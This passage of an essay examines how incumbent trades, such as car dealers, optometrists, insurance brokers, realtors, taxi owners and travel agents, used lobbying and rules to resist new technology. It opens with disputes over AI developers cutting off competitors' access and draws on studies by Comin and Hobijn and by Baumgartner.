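Other developers have cut off competitors with less effect. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of the tool's direct access to Anthropic models. Windsurf's users lost a popular option at short notice, but Windsurf could still offer them other companies' models. A chatbot company that loses WhatsApp has no similar way to reach the same people.

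Three months after the Commission's order, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, which put Meta on the other side of the argument. Meta complained that a business that turns away an agent is turning away a customer, an argument OpenAI could have made against Meta the previous October.

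## How often incumbents have held off automation

Most fights over AI agents are too recent to have a clear winner. Older technologies give a better idea of how often established businesses keep out a cheaper rival, and for how long.

### Twenty technologies in 23 countries

Until 2005, all the evidence that incumbents hold off new technology was anecdotal, according to Comin and Hobijn (2005) in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*. Their examples include Florence, which forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in 1299, and the scribes of Paris, who delayed printing there for 20 years. They set out to test whether lobbying slows the spread of technology in general. The published version (2009) uses data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries.

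Nobody kept lobbying records for two centuries, so the two economists had to measure lobbying indirectly. They reasoned that a lobby needs something worth defending. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and no regulation could have saved the couriers. The telephone was a much smaller improvement on the telegraph, so a modest barrier could protect telegraph companies for years. A lobby also needs a government that can be persuaded. If lobbying matters, a country's institutions should therefore affect telephones more than they affected telegraphs. In words, the model is:

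adoption = the usual level for that technology and year + effect of income, schooling and electricity + effect of institutions + extra effect of institutions when there is a close older rival

The last term, which is the test, shows that technologies with a close rival spread more slowly, relative to those without one, where courts were weak, democracy was limited or the military governed. The same was true where the legislature was freer to act on its own. This is less obvious, because people usually consider an independent legislature a good institution. Legislatures with the top score on that measure can, among other things, override a veto.

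In nineteenth-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic obstructed railways, and by the end of the century the country had 829 km of track. Portugal was about as undemocratic but had no canal trade to protect, and it had almost three times as much track in a country about a hundredth of the size.

By one of Comin and Hobijn's estimates, lobbying explains about half of the variation in how widely countries adopted technologies with a close rival. The estimate is uncertain because, as they concede, they have no direct measure of lobbying. Their method would also count as lobbying anything else that makes weak courts worse for telephones than for telegraphs. They also apply a score for courts from the early 1980s to the whole period. In one of the stricter checks, which removed fixed differences between countries, the effects of democracy and military rule fell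 by about half and were no longer statistically significant, but the effect of a free-acting legislature persisted.

The model also assumes that the better technology wins in the end, so the study can't show that it always does. More usefully, the model includes the possibility that the old industry makes its deal with the government before the new one has any firms to lobby.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

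The best evidence on American lobbying comes from Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which people lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002, and followed each for four years. They conducted 315 interviews, grouped participants who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides", and added up each side's lobbyists, spending and campaign contributions (Baumgartner 2008, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*).

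Policy usually didn't change. It was the same on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four. On the other 40, the change was more often significant (27 issues) than modest (13).

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 50%. The side with more high-level allies in government won 78% of the time, though the researchers could make that comparison on only 23 issues. The team's book, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), reports that resources explain less than 5% of success. Baumgartner told the magazine UNC Endeavors that the researchers were all shocked.

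*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes two lobbying efforts that failed. Banks tried for decades to limit the growth of credit unions, which are small non-profit lenders, but kept losing because credit unions were popular and had a friendly regulator. In the second case, nearly 100 groups asked Congress to repeal a 3% phone-bill tax dating from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised against them, and the House passed the repeal with two votes against, but it then died because the Senate had other priorities.

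The data can understate the power of rich incumbents because, as Baumgartner argues, existing policy already reflects what the powerful won in earlier rounds. A trade that got the rule it wanted in 1995 and has kept it since appears as a case where nothing changed, perhaps with very little spending. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of existing policy lobby far less than challengers do.

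Resources also look more important when the researchers compare each side with its opponents. The table gives the estimated chances of success within two years. A "poorer" side is at the 20th percentile for resource advantage over its opponents, and a "richer" one is at the 80th.

| Side | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Poorer defender of existing policy | 76% |
| Richer defender of existing policy | 94% |
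| Defender, when the White House wants change | 29% |
| Poorer challenger | 17% |
| Richer challenger | 32% |
| Challenger, when the White House is opposed | 6% |

Poorly funded defenders of existing policy do far better than well-funded challengers. The president's position matters more than money, which fits what happened to Direct File. The effect of money also shrinks over time, and for challengers it had disappeared after four years.

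A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the study's sample centres on Congress, while groups may have more influence over agencies, where fewer opponents turn up. Licensing boards and state insurance departments are agencies of this kind. Most of the 98 issues also had organised opponents, whereas Olson's theory is mainly about rules that nobody organises against. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of a few top interest groups do affect which policies the government adopts. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that his finding and the study's can both hold, because money cancels out across whole coalitions while a few entrenched groups keep winning.

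### Car dealers and optometrists

American states have for decades had laws that require carmakers to sell through independent dealers. The early laws protected dealers from manufacturers that might open showrooms nearby and undercut them. Tesla, Rivian and Lucid have no dealers and want to sell online or from their own showrooms, and dealers have used the laws to stop them.

Car dealers in Texas have so far held off direct sales by manufacturers. The state told Lucid in 2021 that it couldn't sell cars at its showroom in Plano, and Lucid sued. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ban in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston*. Judge Higginbotham (2026) counted seventeen states with similar provisions, some with exceptions for makers of electric cars.

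Washington State, by contrast, allowed Rivian to sell directly to customers in 2026, after the company threatened to put the question to voters. According to CBT News' *Rivian secures direct-sales win in Washington*, Rivian put nearly $5 million into a ballot campaign and planned to spend up to $25 million, which forced the legislature to compromise. Castillo's *Rivian Can Officially Sell Direct in Washington State* (2026) reports that Rivian got its dealer licence in September.

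The compromise is narrow. According to Sidley's *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles*, a manufacturer must make only electric cars, never have signed a dealer franchise, and have had a service centre in the state by 1 January 2026. Requiring a service centre answers one of the dealers' better arguments, that somebody local has to do repairs and recalls, but the deadline only shuts out later entrants. Ohio passed a similar law in 2014 that allowed Tesla to sell directly but barred later manufacturers, according to Dealership Guy's *Rivian sues Ohio over ban on direct car sales* (2025). Ohioans who want a Rivian buy it in another state and have it shipped.

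Scout, a Volkswagen brand that hasn't sold a car yet, is still in court over its plan to sell directly (Lee 2026, *Scout Hasn't Sold a Car Yet*). Dealers have sued it in several states, including Washington (CBT News). A New Jersey bill from October 2026, summarised in Amendment's *S4750 New Jersey*, would repeal an existing exception, the law that lets Tesla and other makers of zero-emission cars sell there.

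Optometrists in South Carolina had no such law, so they got one passed. From 2014, Opternative (now Visibly) offered an eye test that people took at home with a computer and a phone. The test was free, and for $35 a licensed eye doctor in the customer's state reviewed the results and decided whether to write a prescription. Only people aged 18 to 55 who already had a prescription could use the service.

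In May 2016 the legislature banned prescriptions based only on such a test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill because she thought it used health rules "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". The legislature overrode her veto 98 to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate. The optometrists' association had lobbied for the law and emailed its members that the company was now "PROHIBITED BY LAW", according to KevinMD's *How South Carolina's eye care laws are blocking telemedicine innovation* (2024), an article by the company's lawyers.

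Opternative sued that October and lost in the state supreme court in January 2026. The opinion (FindLaw, *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*) relies on two eye specialists, who explained that an in-person exam can reveal glaucoma, diabetes or damage from a badly fitting contact lens, none of which an online eye chart can detect. The American Optometric Association (2024) similarly presents the law as holding remote tests to the same standard of care as eye doctors.

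These are real benefits, but the court did not have to weigh them against the drawbacks, because under the test it applied, a challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for a law. The judges accepted that the same two experts' statements also partly supported the other side, and they cited no figures on missed disease from the 35 states where the test is available. The state's ophthalmologists, who are medical doctors, didn't share the optometrists' worry. One of them, Kurt Heitman, said that young, healthy people with glasses don't need to come in every year (Holdman, 2026, *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams*).

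Judging by the Opternative case, a human sign-off requirement may not settle the argument over automation. A licensed doctor already approved every prescription, but the optometrists also wanted an office visit, which is when patients buy glasses.

### When free software is an illegal gift

Zenefits gave small businesses free software for payroll, holidays and staff records. It made its money when some of them bought health insurance through it, collecting the commission that a local broker would have earned. In late 2014 Utah's insurance department decided that the free software was an illegal rebate, meaning a gift to attract insurance customers. Griffith (2015) reports in *Utah reverses ban on Zenefits, a disruptive software startup* that the department asked for up to $97,000 and two years' probation unless Zenefits began to charge for the software.

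Utah's insurance commissioner, Todd Kiser, had founded an insurance agency, and Zenefits' chief executive suspected that friends in the trade had influenced him. But a state regulator told Fortune (2014) that Utah's law on rebates was far more explicit than other states', so Kiser may just have been applying it. Zenefits stopped taking new customers in Utah, kept its existing ones and started a petition. Its investors, including the actor Jared Leto, publicised the cause. The governor signed a law permitting the free software in April 2015, less than five months after the dispute became public.

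Washington State's commissioner issued a similar order in 2016. An administrative judge sided with Zenefits, but a second official reversed the judge's decision in November 2017, and the order stood. *Washington State Should Amend Its Anti-Rebate Laws* (Gregory and Hanson, 2018), which takes Zenefits' side, cites testimony that the average customer in Washington was paying more than $1,000 a year for something that was free in Oregon.

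They also suggest that Washington's bill stalled, while Utah's passed, because it was poorly drafted. Utah allowed free products only if the broker offered them to everyone on the same terms, which suits software because another copy costs almost nothing. Washington's draft left out that condition, so a broker could have given football tickets to one favoured client. That gave opponents a respectable objection, and the existing rule stayed in place.

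Licensing violations were a worse problem for Zenefits than its free software. Its chief executive resigned in February 2016 after the company found that some staff had sold insurance without the right licences and that others had used a program to skip part of a training course. In 2017 it began handing its insurance customers to outside brokers, so brokers got much of the business back even though they had lost the fight over the rule in Utah.

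### Rules that estate agents wrote themselves

In 2005 the Justice Department sued the National Association of Realtors, whose members control the shared listing databases, over rules that let traditional brokers withhold listings from online brokers. The association agreed to drop the rules in a 2008 settlement. By then, several states, including Texas, had passed laws requiring every broker to provide a minimum level of service, which hurt brokers who charged a flat fee just to enter listings.

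By then anyone could look through homes for sale on a public website, though access to those listings had once been a good part of what an agent offered. Sellers still typically paid a commission of 5% or 6% of the price, split between their own agent and the buyer's, because the association's rules required every listing to include an offer of payment to the buyer's agent. A seller who offered less risked having buyers' agents steer clients to other homes.

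That rule lasted about thirty years. In October 2023 a Missouri jury found that the association and several large brokers had conspired to keep commissions high, and awarded nearly $1.8 billion in damages. The association settled for $418 million in March 2024, and that August it stopped allowing offers of commission in the databases. Buyers now have to agree to their agent's fee in writing before they tour a home.

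The change has so far saved people very little. Redfin, an online brokerage, put the average buyer's agent commission at about 2.4% in 2025, roughly where it was before. Agents can still ask a seller to pay it, though not through the database, and most sellers agree. Evidently, an intermediary can lose a rule that protects its income and still keep that income for some time if customers are used to paying.

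### Uber's customers as a lobby

Taxi owners had the kind of protection Stigler described. Most large American cities limited the number of taxis or set their fares, and a New York licence sold for more than $1 million in 2014. Uber let people with ordinary cars carry passengers, generally without first getting permission from the cities. By 2018, New York licences were selling for less than $200,000, and nearly every state had passed a law legalising services like Uber.

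Taxi passengers were poorly organised, as Olson would predict, but Uber could reach all its customers through their phones at almost no cost, and they could respond with a tap. When Washington, DC, considered a high minimum fare for Uber in 2012, council members received 50,000 emails within a day, by the company's count, and dropped the idea. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the number of Uber cars in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed no cars or very long waits, and the city dropped the plan within days.

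The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call this platform power in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). People who use a service every day become its allies without joining any group, and politicians are wary of annoying them. Culpepper and Thelen also think the power weakens when people start to judge the company as citizens, not only as customers. New York fits that well. The city did cap new licences in 2018, even though Uber had far more customers than in 2015, because congestion, drivers' low pay and several drivers' suicides were in the news.

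Austin is harder for the theory to explain. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a local vote to avoid fingerprint checks for drivers, and lost by 56% to 44%. Both left the city, then returned a year later when the Texas legislature overruled Austin. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), stress how often Uber won by getting state legislatures to take the decision away from cities. Uber needed paid lobbyists as well as supporters to do this.

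Customers had less influence in Germany, where taxi firms won. A Frankfurt court banned Uber's service with unlicensed drivers nationwide in 2015, and the company has since worked there with licensed operators. One likely reason customers had less influence is that the ban came before many Germans depended on the service.

### Travel agents with nothing to defend

Until 1995, US airlines paid travel agents about 10% of the price of a ticket. Delta then capped the commission at $50 for a domestic return trip, and other airlines copied it. They cut the rate twice more as people began to book online, and in 2002 the large airlines stopped paying standard commissions.

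No law had ever required the payments. Agents sued the airlines for colluding on the 1995 cap and won a settlement of more than $80 million, but the cap stayed. They then went to Congress, which set up a commission. Its November 2002 report did not recommend making airlines pay again. The United States had more than 120,000 travel agents in 2000 and about 65,000 in the mid-2010s. Those who remained mostly charged customers a fee, or sold cruises and complicated trips for which suppliers still paid them.

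### Four conditions

Four conditions might explain who won: whether the incumbent already had a rule to defend, whether people could use the new product before regulators acted, whether states or boards made the decision, and whether courts limited the protection. The table splits car dealers and insurance brokers by state because their results differed.

| Incumbent | Existing rule? | Used before regulators acted? | Who decided | Did courts limit it? | Result |
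|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealers, Texas | Yes | Partly, by buying elsewhere | State | No | Ban still stands |
| Car dealers, Washington | Yes | Partly, by buying elsewhere | State, under threat of a ballot | No | Narrow exception in 2026 |
| Optometrists, South Carolina | No | Partly, for two years | State | No | New ban has held for ten years |
| Insurance brokers, Utah | Yes | Yes | State | No | Ban lasted less than five months |
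| Insurance brokers, Washington | Yes | Yes | State official | No | Ban still held in mid-2018 |
| Estate agents | Yes, a private one | No | Trade association | Yes | Rule lasted about thirty years |
| Taxi owners, most of the US | Yes | Yes | Cities, then states | Rarely | Lost within about five years |
| Travel agents | No | Yes | Airlines and Congress | Nothing to limit | Lost |

In these eight contests, incumbents did no better when they already had a rule in their favor. They kept the rule for a long time in three of the six cases where they had one, and won one of the two where they needed a new one. Baumgartner's random sample is strong evidence that an existing rule does help, and it deserves more weight, since these eight contests are well known partly because a challenger was strong enough to threaten the rule.

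Early use predicts the outcomes better. Incumbents lost in three of the four cases where people were freely using the product before regulators acted, and held on in three of the four where they weren't. This is weak evidence, because coin flips would match at least six of the eight outcomes about one time in seven. With four conditions tested, at least one would match that well by chance nearly half the time.

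The two exceptions are more informative than the count. Opternative had two years in South Carolina, but people need a new prescription only every year or two and don't miss the service in between, while Uber's customers noticed its absence the same evening. In Washington State, Zenefits had customers with $1,000 a year at stake and still lost, because the bill to help them never left committee. Early use seems to matter when people use the product often and somebody can turn their annoyance into a vote. Rivian did that with a ballot measure, but Texas and South Carolina don't let citizens put a law to a statewide vote. Rivian is considering Ohio, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Nebraska next, according to CBT News, and all four allow such votes.

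State control explains little about which side won, since states decided most of these cases and sided with incumbents in some and challengers in others. But a challenger that loses in one state can keep operating in others, as Visibly does in 35 states.

An incumbent is much safer in court with a statute than with a rule that its own trade association or board has written, as the North Carolina dental board found. Courts upheld the Texas and South Carolina laws, but they brought down the estate agents' commission rule, which was a private agreement and so had to comply with antitrust law. Courts can also refuse to help an incumbent, as when an Illinois judge dismissed the dealers' challenge to Rivian's and Lucid's licences (CBT News' *Rivian and Lucid direct sales model legal in Illinois, judge rules*).

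### Contests that left no record

A list of famous fights leaves out the incumbents that never fought. Video rental shops and photo labs lost most of their business to new technology without seeking any rule that people remember. Suppose, for illustration, that new technology threatens 100 trades, 40 ask for protection and 20 get it. Someone who studies only the 40 will think that incumbents win half the time, but only a fifth of the threatened trades won protection. Leaving out the trades that never asked always makes incumbents look more successful than they were.

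Products that nobody launched distort the record in the opposite direction, making incumbents look less successful than they are. A founder who reads about what happened in South Carolina may decide not to launch an online hearing test, and no court or newspaper will mention it. Opternative might have left the state quietly if public-interest lawyers hadn't taken its case. These victories take incumbents the least effort and are probably the most common kind, since they require only an existing rule and a challenger who knows about it.

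Random sampling fixes part of this problem. In an earlier study, Baumgartner and Leech showed that researchers who pick prominent issues find many rival groups, while a random sample includes many issues with almost no rivals. But even a random sample of lobbying contains only issues that somebody lobbied about. It would not include an estate agents' rule in a year when nobody challenged it, and for most of the rule's thirty years nobody with enough money did.
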